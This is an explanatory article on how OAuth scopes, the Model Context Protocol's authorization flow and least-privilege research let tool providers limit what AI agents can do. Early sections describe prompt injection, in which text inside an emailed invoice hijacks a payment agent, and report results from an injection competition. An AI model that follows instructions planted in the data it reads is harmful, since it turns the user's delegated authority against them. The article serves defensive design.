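# OAuth Scopes and Delegated Authorization as Tool-Provider Enforcement for AI Agents

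## How a user delegates access to an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling outside services, such as a mailbox, a bank account or a code repository. These services are the agent's tools, and an organisation that runs one is a tool provider. The model receives a description of each tool and produces a structured request. The software around the model sends the request and returns the answer, which may change what the model does next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. This includes both looking up an email and sending money.

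A tool provider needs to know which requests the user has allowed. On the web, the usual way is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account at another company without sharing the password. OAuth is older than AI agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out version 2.0 for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), still a draft, combines that text with later security amendments and removes features that turned out to be insecure.

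Suppose a user tells an assistant to read an invoice in their email and pay it. The assistant holds two permissions at a mail provider, `mail.read` and `mail.send`, and one at a bank, `payments.write`. It can fetch the message, find the payee and the amount, and tell the bank to pay. The mail provider and the bank did not build the assistant, and they have no dealings with each other.

### Prompt injection

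The invoice comes from outside, and anyone who can email the user can put text in the same stream as the user's instruction to the model. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt", according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as quoted by the news site CyberScoop. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* likens the model to a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that an attacker tricks into using it on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but the article describes a language model as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and damage of attacks instead of waiting for a fix.

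*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts at such attacks against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it. Roughly 3 percent of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates probably overstate the chance that a single email with a false invoice would work, because participants could see the whole conversation and a stranger sending the email could not, but a stranger can send many emails. Model family and training method predicted resistance better than capability did, which is a reason not to expect the problem to fade merely because models improve.

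Model developers still commission tests for prompt injection. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the testing firm Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents and inserted attack text only at points any outsider could reasonably reach, such as an inbox.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC recommends deterministic safeguards on what the model can do. It also reports that the agency recommends least privilege, which means giving the model no more authority than the party interacting with it. That advice does not specify who should write the safeguards or where they should run.

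### Who can limit a tool call

Four parties can limit the assistant's calls. The agent platform, the company whose software runs the model and sends its requests, can hold every payment until the user approves it. The developer who connects the assistant to the two services chooses which permissions to request, and could leave out `mail.send`, since paying an invoice does not require it. The user can decline a permission or withdraw it later. The tool provider, here the mail company or the bank, can refuse the call. One company may fill more than one of these roles, as when a platform writes its own connectors.

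Client-side rules are limits that the agent's own software or platform checks before sending a call. Provider-side enforcement means that the tool provider or its authorization server checks limits, outside the agent's control.

Surapani and colleagues instead divide authority into five layers: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoints. They include the agents because authority passes through them, but they do not treat the main agent as an inherently trusted decision-maker. They also point out that an endpoint has two roles. The mail service controls access to the mailbox, and it also supplies the message bodies, where an attacker can write instructions.

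### Why the application does not hold the password

Without a scheme like OAuth, a user who wants an application to reach an account elsewhere has to give it the password. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs a customer's photographs from a photo-sharing site. The printing service has to store the password, usually in clear text, and gets access to everything in the account. The customer cannot limit that access to some photographs or to one week, and can end it only by changing the password, which also locks out every other application that uses it. An attacker who breaks into any of these applications gets the password and all the data it protects. Hardt and colleagues add that people reuse passwords, so a breach may also affect their accounts on unrelated services.

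If the invoice assistant had the user's bank password, it could do whatever the user can do at the bank, and the bank would have trouble telling the assistant from the user. Under OAuth, the assistant receives a separate credential, the access token, with its own limits and lifetime. The user signs in only with the bank, so the bank can add a second sign-in factor without any change to the assistant.

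### The roles and the flow

OAuth defines four roles. The resource owner is the party who can grant access, in this case the user. The client is the application that makes the requests, here the assistant. The authorization server signs the user in, obtains consent where needed and issues access tokens. The resource server holds the data or performs the action, and checks the token. A provider may run the two servers as one system or separately, and one authorization server may issue tokens for several resource servers.

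The assistant first needs a client identifier from the bank. To get one, its developer typically registers the assistant by hand on the bank's website, agrees to the terms, and lists the redirect address where the bank may send users back. The authorization-code flow, the usual way to obtain a user's grant, then runs as follows.

1. The assistant sends the user's browser to the bank's authorization server. The request contains the client identifier, the permission it wants (`payments.write`) and a code challenge. To make the challenge, the assistant generates a random secret of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and computes its SHA-256 hash.
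2. The user signs in on the bank's own page. The page should name the assistant and the access it requests, and the user approves or refuses.
3. On approval, the bank sends the browser back to the redirect address with an authorization code. The OAuth 2.1 draft recommends that the code expire within ten minutes.
4. The assistant sends the code and the code verifier directly to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from the first step. If they match, it returns an access token.
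5. The assistant attaches the token to each request it sends to the bank's payments service. The service checks the token, then performs the payment or refuses it.

The code keeps the access token out of the browser, where other software might read it. The bank sends the token directly to the assistant. The code does pass through the browser, but a thief who copies it there cannot redeem it without the verifier. This use of a one-time secret is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and OAuth 2.1 requires it in nearly all cases. A code also works only once. If a second valid request arrives with the same code, the authorization server must deny it and should revoke the tokens it issued for the first.

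The user repeats these steps at the mail provider, and the assistant then has two tokens from two authorization servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to discover and call external tools, defines its own version of this flow.

### What limits a token carries

A scope is a named permission attached to a token. OAuth doesn't define scope names, so each authorization server defines its own. An application requests multiple scopes in a space-separated list, such as `mail.read mail.send`. If the server grants less than the application requested, it must report what it granted.

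A token's audience is the one service the authorization server issued it for, and only that service should accept it. Hardt and colleagues recommend that a token include its audience, preferably a single resource server, and they require each resource server to check the audience on every request. The mail provider should therefore reject a token issued for the bank, even if the token is genuine.

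Access tokens are typically bearer tokens, which anyone holding a copy can use without further proof of identity. The OAuth 2.1 draft advises servers to bind the token to a cryptographic secret that the sender must prove it has. This stops a thief who has copied the token, but not a hijacked assistant, which legitimately holds both the token and the secret. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a server cannot distinguish one action under a token from any other action the scope permits.

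The authorization server sets how long an access token lasts, often stating the lifetime in seconds (3,600, or one hour, in the draft's example), and can revoke the token early. So that the user doesn't have to sign in again each time a token expires, the server may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for a new access token. The application sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the payments service, and cannot use it to get a wider scope than the user approved. An assistant can therefore pay invoices while the user is asleep, but it can also keep its access long after the invoice that prompted the grant, unless the refresh token expires or the user revokes it.

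### What makes the provider a policy author

The provider sets policy first, because users can delegate only the scopes it offers. Sharma and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can ask whether to grant the agent permission to transfer money, and the user must accept or give up the task. A bank that offers separate scopes for viewing balances and making payments has already decided much of what any agent can do with its customers' accounts.

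The provider also decides which applications may request access. When an application has registered itself automatically, its credentials show that repeated requests come from the same instance, but they do not identify who runs it. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a provider may limit the scopes such an application can request and shorten the life of its tokens, and may allow more to a developer whose identity it has verified and who has signed a contract. One reason for the caution is consent phishing, in which an attacker registers an application and sends the victim a link to the real authorization server. The victim signs in properly, perhaps with hardware that resists ordinary phishing, and then approves the attacker's request. Restricting which applications can request sensitive scopes helps against this attack, while strong sign-in does not, because the victim is signing in to the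 real server.

The resource server can refuse a request even when the agent presents a token. On every request, it must check that the token has not expired, that the token's scope covers the request, and that the request meets the server's other policies. It normally answers an invalid token with HTTP status 401 and an insufficient scope with 403.

Accounts differ on how much this last check decides. The OAuth 2.1 draft describes an arrangement in which the authorization server evaluates policy once, when it creates the token, and the resource server then only has to validate it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that OAuth handles delegation, while the resource server still makes the actual authorization decisions. The two accounts are compatible if a scope is an upper limit. The `payments.write` scope lets the assistant use the payments service, but the bank may still reject a payment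 because the account is short of funds or the amount exceeds the customer's own daily limit.

Because these checks run on the provider's machines, prompt injection can change what the assistant asks for but cannot edit the bank's code or add a scope to the bank's records. *aiAuthZ* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a gateway on a separate host from the agent. The agent has no credentials for the host that stores the policy and keys, so it cannot forge an approval or rewrite the gateway's rules. The gateway applies the user's policy ahead of the workspace's, and by default it denies any tool that the policy does not list. So someone other than the tool provider can run a check that the agent cannot tamper with. But a gateway protects an account only if the agent has no other route to it, whereas a request to pay from a bank account has to reach the bank.

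### Which party sees which call

The bank's position has a cost in information, as the invoice task shows when the assistant also emails a receipt at the end.

| Step | Mail provider | Bank | Agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives the instruction | Nothing | Nothing | The instruction |
| The assistant fetches the invoice (`mail.read`) | The request and the message | Nothing | The request and the message |
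| The model picks out payee and amount | Nothing | Nothing | The model's output |
| The assistant orders the payment (`payments.write`) | Nothing | Payee, amount and token | The request and the reply |
| The assistant emails a receipt (`mail.send`) | Recipient, text and token | Nothing | The request and the reply |

The user sees the two consent pages and whatever the platform displays. The developer sees the calls only if its connector runs on its own server, between the platform and the two providers. The bank receives a payee, an amount and a valid token, but not the invoice or the user's request, so it cannot check the payment against either. The mail provider carries the invoice and the emailed receipt but does not see the payment order sent to the bank. Only the platform handles both the email and the payment, and its software also passes the invoice text to the model.

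## The authorization flow of the Model Context Protocol

In the invoice example, the assistant's developer registered it with the mail provider and the bank before any user signed in. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has to work without this advance registration. Under MCP, an AI application contains an MCP client, which sends tool calls, and a tool provider runs an MCP server, which exposes tools and answers the calls. According to an MCP blog post on client registration, users commonly connect the two by entering the server's address in the application. The application's developer may therefore never have heard of the service the user picks.

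The current *Authorization* specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, makes the MCP server the OAuth resource server and the MCP client the OAuth client. It adds steps to the OAuth flow so that the client can find the right authorization server and identify itself to that server. Like most internet standards, it marks requirements with MUST, recommendations with SHOULD and options with MAY.

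### Finding the authorization server

Suppose the mail provider runs an MCP server at `https://mcp.example.com`, and the user enters that address. The assistant sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    scope="mail.read",
    resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The `scope` value names the permission the request needs. The address leads to the server's protected-resource metadata, a JSON file in the Internet Engineering Task Force's RFC 9728 format. The MCP server MUST publish this file, and the file MUST list at least one authorization server, here `https://auth.example.com`. If the 401 response omits the address, the client MUST look for the file at fixed locations on the server. If the file lists several authorization servers, the client chooses one and MUST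 keep separate credentials and tokens for each.

The client then downloads the authorization server's metadata, which lists its sign-in and token addresses and the features it supports. The server can publish this metadata in the format from OAuth (RFC 8414) or the one from OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. The server MUST offer at least one, and the client MUST support both.

This second file also contains an issuer, the authorization server's identifier, which MUST exactly match the identifier the client used to build the file's address. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a file at `attacker.example` that lists `https://honest.example` as its issuer. A client that accepted this file would mistake the attacker's server for the honest one, so the client MUST reject it.

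### The authorization request

The client now opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request looks like this, with line breaks added and the random values shortened:

```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fclient.json
    &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2Flocalhost%3A3000%2Fcallback
    &scope=mail.read
    &state=af0ifj...
    &code_challenge=E9Melh...
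    &code_challenge_method=S256
    &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com
Host: auth.example.com
```

The `client_id` here is the URL of a file in which the assistant describes itself. The authorization server MUST check that the `redirect_uri` exactly matches a return address registered for that client, which prevents an attacker from sending the user and the authorization code to another website. The client SHOULD discard any response that does not return the random `state` value it sent.

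The code challenge is part of PKCE, which uses a one-time secret to protect the authorization code. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to check the authorization server's metadata for a list of supported challenge methods and to refuse to continue if the list is missing. Without this rule, a client could send a challenge to a server that ignores it, and someone who stole the authorization code could then redeem it without the secret.

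### The issuer check

Once the user approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a code and, under the `iss` parameter, its own identifier:

```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://localhost:3000/callback?code=SplxlO...
    &state=af0ifj...
    &iss=https%3A%2F%2Fauth.example.com
```

*OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207), by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, defines the `iss` parameter as a defence against mix-up attacks. These attacks matter to MCP because one client may use many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them.

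1. The user connects the assistant to an attacker's MCP server, which names the attacker's authorization server.
2. The attacker's authorization server passes the browser on to the mail provider's authorization server. The user sees a familiar page and approves.
3. The mail provider returns a genuine authorization code to the assistant.
4. The assistant treats the code as the attacker's and sends it, along with the PKCE secret, to the attacker's token address.
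5. The attacker redeems the code at the mail provider and receives a token for the user's mailbox.

A fuller draft of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* explains why the other checks fail here. PKCE alone does not help because the client itself sends the secret to the attacker. The resource parameter also fails when the attacker's server intercepts the request before it reaches the honest server.

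For the issuer check, the client MUST record the expected issuer before it opens the browser. It then compares that record, character by character, with any `iss` value in the response. In the attack above, the recorded identifier is the attacker's but the response contains the mail provider's, so the client stops before sending the code anywhere. It also MUST NOT display the error text from a mismatched response. The comparison relies on the earlier check of the metadata file, because the two values would match if the attacker's server could claim the mail provider's identifier as its own.

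An authorization server SHOULD send `iss`, but it doesn't have to. If the server's metadata declares that it sends `iss` and a response lacks it, the client MUST reject the response. If the metadata doesn't declare this and the response lacks `iss`, the client proceeds, so customers of an honest provider that omits `iss` remain exposed to the attack. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to change this SHOULD to a MUST.

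### Binding the token to one server

The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and repeats the `resource` value:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com

grant_type=authorization_code&code=SplxlO...
    &code_verifier=dBjftJ...
    &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fclient.json
    &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2Flocalhost%3A3000%2Fcallback
    &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com
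```

The client uses the resource parameter, defined in RFC 8707, to tell the authorization server which MCP server it intends to use the token with. Den Delimarsky, a contributor to the specification, describes the phishing attack the requirement is meant to prevent in *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* on den.dev. A user looks for a travel service and finds `https://traveI.example.com`, where the last letter of "travel" is a capital I. The fake MCP server has copied the real one's metadata, so the client sends the user to the real authorization server, where the user signs in and approves access. Without a resource value, the client could receive a token that works at the real travel service. It would then send the token to the fake server, whose operator could use it to read the user's data.

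The client sets the resource value to the address it has connected to, so the fake server cannot make the client use the real service's address instead. The authorization server can show that address on the consent page, or refuse an address it does not recognise. If the user approves anyway, the token's audience is the fake server, so the real service rejects the token.

That rejection is the MCP server's part of the work. The client MUST send the token in a header with every request, and MUST NOT put it in the web address:

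```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbG...
```

The MCP server MUST check that the authorization server issued the token for this MCP server, which prevents someone who obtains a token at one service from using it at another. The MCP server also MUST NOT forward the token to any other service.

The defence against look-alike servers can fail if the authorization server doesn't support the resource parameter. The client MUST send the parameter regardless, but the authorization server may ignore it and issue a token anyway, so Delimarsky calls it a "best-effort" mitigation. If the token names no audience, any MCP server that follows the rules should reject it, unless the server can confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it. But if the authorization server names the real travel service as the audience in every token, whatever the client requested,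 the real service will accept a token stolen through the fake one.

### Three ways for a client to identify itself

The client needs an identifier before it can send an authorization request. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows three ways to get one.

| Method | Source of the identifier | What the authorization server stores | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | A developer or user registers the client in advance | A record of the client | Someone must register with every authorization server |
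| Client ID metadata document | The client publishes a file and uses its web address | No permanent record, though it may cache the file | The client's developer must host the file |
| Dynamic client registration | The client requests an identifier through an open endpoint | A record for each registration, often one per installation | Deprecated since July 2026 |

According to the Model Context Protocol site, a client that supports all three registration methods SHOULD first try a pre-registered identifier if it has one, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration. If none of these works, it asks the user to enter the client details.

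MCP first used dynamic client registration to handle unknown clients. The engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that OAuth had assumed developers know in advance which service their application will call. He said practically nobody had implemented dynamic registration before MCP required it.

Wider use revealed problems with dynamic client registration. In an example from the blog post on client registration, one person runs Claude Desktop on a Windows computer and a Mac, which creates two registrations for the same application. An administrator may see thousands of such records, and anyone can add more because the endpoint cannot require a sign-in. Deleting old records is also risky. According to *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025), the client is not notified of the deletion, which often leaves the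 user with no way to recover. Aaron Parecki co-authored the OAuth 2.1 draft, helped write MCP's authorization rules, and works for Okta, which sells identity services.

Parecki (2025) predicted in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that most commercial providers would not enable open registration on their main systems, because an application that registers itself does not identify its developer. Google, for example, requires a developer account before it issues client credentials.

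A client MUST NOT use credentials from pre-registration or dynamic registration at any authorization server other than the one that issued them. Without this rule, an MCP server could change its metadata to name an attacker's authorization server, and the client might send its secret there. Client ID metadata documents do not need this restriction, because their URLs are public and work at any authorization server that supports them.

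### What a metadata document proves

The assistant's file could look like this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Invoice Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The first three fields are mandatory. When the client identifier is a web address, the authorization server SHOULD fetch the file at that address. It MUST then check that the `client_id` in the file matches the address and that the file lists the redirect address in the request. If both checks pass, the provider knows that whoever controls `assistant.example` chose this name and these redirect addresses. Someone else who uses a web-based client's identifier cannot add their own website to the redirect addresses in the file. A client that runs on a web server can offer stronger proof of its identity by publishing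 a public key in the file and signing its token requests with the private key.

The document does not prove that its `client_name` is accurate. Anyone can buy a domain and publish a document there with the name of a well-known application. The provider can counter this by accepting only domains it trusts or by warning users about unfamiliar ones.

The metadata document also does not prove that a program on the user's computer is the one it describes. Desktop applications often receive the authorization code at a `localhost` address, which points back to the same computer, where other programs can also listen. A malicious program can send the real application's metadata address as its `client_id` and wait for the code at a local port. The provider fetches the real application's document, the user sees that application's name and approves, and the code goes to the malicious program. PKCE does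 not stop this, because the malicious program created the secret itself.

The blog post rates the cost of the attack as medium because the attacker must first persuade the user to run the program. The authorization server MUST display the host name of the redirect address, and it SHOULD add a warning if the client lists only `localhost` addresses. But the genuine application may also show `localhost`, so the user learns little from the name.

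The same post proposes signed software statements as a stronger defence. The application's developer would sign the user in on its own server, which would then issue a short-lived signed statement for the authorization server to verify. An attacker would have to break into the developer's server or fool its sign-in. Having the operating system confirm that a program is genuine would be stronger still, but the post describes this as future work.

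Metadata documents also create a risk for the provider, because its authorization server fetches URLs that strangers supply. An attacker could submit the URL of a private administration page inside the provider's network, so the specification advises authorization servers to guard against such requests.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

MCP's first specification, from November 2024, had no authorization framework. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1, as the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) records. In that version, the client looked for the authorization server's metadata at the MCP server's address, so in practice each MCP server had to act as its own authorization server.

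This left security work to people who had set out to publish a tool. In *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* on den.dev, Delimarsky objected that developers, most of whom are not security experts, had to build OAuth flows from scratch. He wanted them to use established identity providers instead. Parecki proposed the protected-resource metadata file, which lets an MCP server point to an authorization server elsewhere. He still wanted that server to issue tokens that work only for the MCP server, so that an agent's token would not also give access to the company's ordinary API. He cited PayPal, whose MCP authorization server immediately redirects users to PayPal's normal sign-in page instead of showing its own.

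The June 2025 revision adopted the separation by classifying MCP servers as resource servers. It also required clients to send the resource parameter "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). On the day of the release, Parecki (2025) thanked the contributors for making the specification more compatible with existing OAuth systems.

The main authorization problem in November 2025 was the number of servers. Parecki argued that no developer could register a new agent by hand with all 2,000 then in the MCP registry. That month's revision made metadata documents a recommended way to identify agents, weeks after the OAuth working group adopted the draft that defines them. The revision also added OpenID Connect discovery and a way to request further scopes during use (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An accompanying extension lets a company's identity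 provider approve connections for employees.

The July 2026 revision focused on preventing clients from confusing one authorization server with another. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) had proposed the issuer check in March to stop mix-up attacks. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists that check, the rule that ties credentials to their issuer, and the deprecation of dynamic registration. The protocol now requires at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed, so dynamic registration should remain until at least July 2027. Clients that still use it MUST specify whether they are web or native applications, because some authorization servers otherwise assume a web application and reject `localhost` addresses.

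*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) emphasises that these changes apply established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. This helps providers that already run OAuth systems. It also means the revision leaves the scope, OAuth's basic unit of permission, unchanged. The July revision was still current in September 2026, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026).

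### What the specification leaves to the provider

Authorization is optional in MCP. A provider that offers it over HTTP SHOULD follow the specification. A server that runs locally and communicates through standard input and output SHOULD NOT, and takes its credentials from its environment instead. The MUST rules therefore apply only to those who choose to implement this flow.

| Party | MUST | SHOULD |
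|---|---|---|
| MCP client | Find the authorization server through the metadata file; use PKCE; send `resource`; check any `iss` it receives | Support metadata documents; request only the scopes it needs |
| MCP server | Publish the metadata file; check each token's audience | Name the required scopes in the 401 response |
| Authorization server | Implement OAuth 2.1; publish its metadata; match redirect addresses exactly | Send `iss`; support metadata documents; issue short-lived access tokens |

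The strictest requirements apply to the MCP client and the MCP server, but the resource parameter and the issuer check work only if the authorization server also implements them. A provider that wants both protections needs an authorization server that supports them, whether it builds or buys one.

The specification also does not cover how the authorization server works internally. The mail provider decides which users may connect an agent, which client domains to accept, how long access lasts and whether to issue refresh tokens. The provider can format every message correctly and still let any client the user approves read the whole mailbox.

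## Choosing and widening scopes

A provider has to decide which of its interface's methods, such as listing or deleting messages, each scope permits. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) counts 10 scopes for Gmail's 79 methods and 84 for Slack's 247. Gmail and Google Calendar nest many of their scopes, so a broad scope includes everything a narrower one permits. Slack and Zoom mostly offer scopes that do not contain one another. Zhu and colleagues also found that Outlook's `Mail.ReadWrite` does not include everything `Mail.Read` permits, although the names suggest that it does.

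Coarse scopes make applications ask for more access than they need. Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, describe a feature that collects travel plans from flight confirmations but has to request access to every message in the mailbox, because Gmail offers no narrower scope that would work. They examined 62 applications from Google's Workspace Marketplace and judged that 50 requested more access than their tasks required. This count is an estimate, because they did not have the source code and inferred each application's needs from its description.

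A provider can add narrower scopes, as Google did with one that lets an application see only the free and busy times on a calendar. The provider then has to keep older applications working, and developers have more scopes to learn. Sharma and colleagues point out that even a narrow scope authorizes an operation without limiting the values in a call, such as payee and amount.

### How the client picks its first scopes

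A Model Context Protocol (MCP) client has little basis for choosing among the scopes of an unfamiliar service, but the MCP specification gives it an order of preference. The client SHOULD request the scopes listed in the server's 401 response. If the response lists none, the client SHOULD request everything under `scopes_supported` in the protected-resource metadata. If that field is missing too, the client omits the scope parameter from its request.

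Despite its name, `scopes_supported` should contain only the scopes needed for basic use. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide lists publishing every scope there as a common mistake. If a provider does this and omits the scope from its 401 response, a client that follows the protocol will request every scope. In the guide's example, an attacker who finds a broadly scoped token in a leaked log can reach files, databases and administrative functions.

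The guide's justification for the fallback is that the authorization server and the user can still decide what to grant. But naming scopes in the 401 response is only a SHOULD, so a narrow first request depends on the provider choosing to name them.

### From `files:read` to `files:write`

Suppose the invoice assistant also uses a storage provider, where it looks up the original order and later saves a copy of the paid invoice. The 401 response named `files:read`, and the assistant's token carries only that scope. When the assistant tries to save the copy, the MCP server refuses:

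```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    scope="files:write",
    error="insufficient_scope",
    error_description="Saving a file needs write access",
    resource_metadata="https://files.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client can now request a token with more scopes, which is known as step-up authorization:

1. The client reads `files:write` from the response.
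2. It adds the scopes it requested earlier, which gives `files:read files:write`.
3. It opens the user's browser at the authorization server with the combined list, and the user approves or refuses.
4. If the user approves, the client obtains a new token and tries to save the file again. After a few failed attempts, it treats the refusal as permanent.

The client has to combine the lists because the 403 response may name only what the failed call requires. A new token with only `files:write` could save the invoice but might no longer open the order. Because the client combines the lists, the server does not have to store which scopes each client holds. The server MUST, however, recognise when a broad scope includes a narrower one, so that it does not reject a token that already suffices.

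The server SHOULD name all the scopes the current operation requires in one response, since otherwise the user may face several consent pages for that operation. The Model Context Protocol guidance also recommends including related scopes that applications often use together, and allows scopes the client may need soon. Each extra scope may save the user a later prompt, but it gives the agent authority that no call has yet needed.

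### Why authority grows, and what would shrink it

The step-up flow adds scopes but has no step for removing them. After saving the invoice, the assistant still holds `files:write` when it reads other documents, and a prompt injection in any of them could exploit that permission. The Model Context Protocol specification is also inconsistent about which scopes the client should carry forward. One passage refers to previously granted scopes, while the step-up instructions refer to previously requested ones. A client that follows the step-up instructions may ask again for a scope the user has refused.

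Expiry removes authority only if the client cannot renew its token. According to Li and colleagues, most OAuth providers end an application's access only after six months without use, and a few never do. Yet of the 62 applications they examined, 43 needed data only during installation or when the user did something, and the other 19 needed it on a schedule.

MiniScope is a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses. When the agent needs a new scope, the user can allow it once, for the session, or always. MiniScope discards the session's permissions when the session ends, unless the user chose "Always allow".

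*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that extra authority should expire even within a session. The agent starts with a small set of baseline permissions and leases any others for a limited time, for example up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Holding extra permissions uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can return one early, and the system withdraws all extra permissions if the budget runs out.

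In the worked example, a coding agent reads a repository for six minutes to diagnose a failed build, holds write access for another six, and then returns both permissions. This costs 93 units, against 240 if it had requested both for 20 minutes at the start. The parameters were chosen to illustrate the model, which has not been tested on working agents, so it is unknown whether agents would respond to the prices. The design also requires every credential the agent can use to pass through the component that issues the leases.

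A single provider could adopt part of this without the budget. GitHub can already issue applications tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories. But withdrawing a read permission does not remove what the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose blocking public writes from any session that has combined private data with untrusted input, even after its permission to read the private data has lapsed.

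### Computing the smallest set of scopes

MiniScope is also designed to keep each new grant small. It holds the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. Before acting, the agent submits its planned calls. MiniScope uses the providers' published documentation to find which scopes permit each call, then computes the smallest set of scopes that covers them all.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call and adding them together does not always give the smallest set. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods accept scopes from more than one branch of the hierarchy, so a scope that is not the narrowest for either of two calls may cover both at a lower total cost. MiniScope therefore solves an integer linear program, in which each scope *v* has a value *x(v)* of 1 if selected and 0 if not:

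```text
minimise    the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes v
subject to  for each call in the plan, at least one selected scope permits it
```

MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it permits. It keeps any scopes the user has already granted and looks for the addition with the lowest total weight. It then asks the user to approve the result and blocks any call outside the granted scopes, even if the agent submits a bad plan.

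Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking a language model to choose the scopes, using synthetic requests for ten real applications. Proprietary models chose the same scopes as MiniScope in 70–83% of cases, and open-source models did so in 20–34%. MiniScope's calculation and checks added only 1–6% to the running time.

The MiniScope paper also examined the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used to reach outside services in late 2025, and found six that requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading mail but requested scopes covering 50 methods, including ones that change and delete mail, when scopes covering 32 would have been enough. The providers' coarse scopes cannot explain these six cases, because MiniScope chose only from scopes the providers already offered.

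MiniScope does not stop an injected agent from making harmful calls within the scopes it holds. The measure it uses to choose scopes also counts deleting a file the same as listing one. Zhu and colleagues note that a developer could substitute another measure, but doing so may change which scopes are chosen.

### When no grant is the smallest

Some tasks have no single smallest grant under the providers' own tables. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, defines a task as a set of operations and a grant as a set of scopes. The grant's footprint is every operation its scopes permit. A grant is sufficient if its footprint includes the whole task, and minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. Two minimal grants can each permit operations that the other does not, so neither is smaller.

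This happens when an agent needs to read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two scopes will do:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods permitted | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The `bigquery` scope reaches fewer services but lets the agent alter more, so a company might prefer it if it worries more about leaks than damage. Xu decides whether a method makes changes mainly from the type of web request it uses, which may be why 61 methods permitted by a scope labelled read-only count as making changes.

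To find out how common such ties are, Xu used tables that Google and Microsoft publish for developers. They cover 23,852 methods in 517 Google interfaces, and 22,305 links between permissions and endpoints in Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365 data. Xu generated the tasks from these tables, for example by grouping the methods that act on one kind of resource, rather than observing them in agents' work.

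| Tasks | Number of tasks | Share with no unique minimal grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for a signed-in work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, acting on the application's own authority | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, acting for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, grouped by resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

These shares describe the providers' tables. They do not measure how often a deployed agent runs into the problem, which would depend on what people ask it to do. The personal-account figure also rests on very few tasks. The gap between the two companies is still informative, and Xu links Google's lower share to its finer scopes within each service.

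Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission on a privilege scale from 1 to 4, but competing minimal grants often have the same level, as in 67.4% and 74.4% of pairs in the two larger Graph groups. One task, listing and creating permission grants, requires either a permission that reaches 355 endpoints or one that reaches 11, and both are level 4. The scale is coarse in general, since it also gives the same level to about 61% of pairs in which one grant contains the other.

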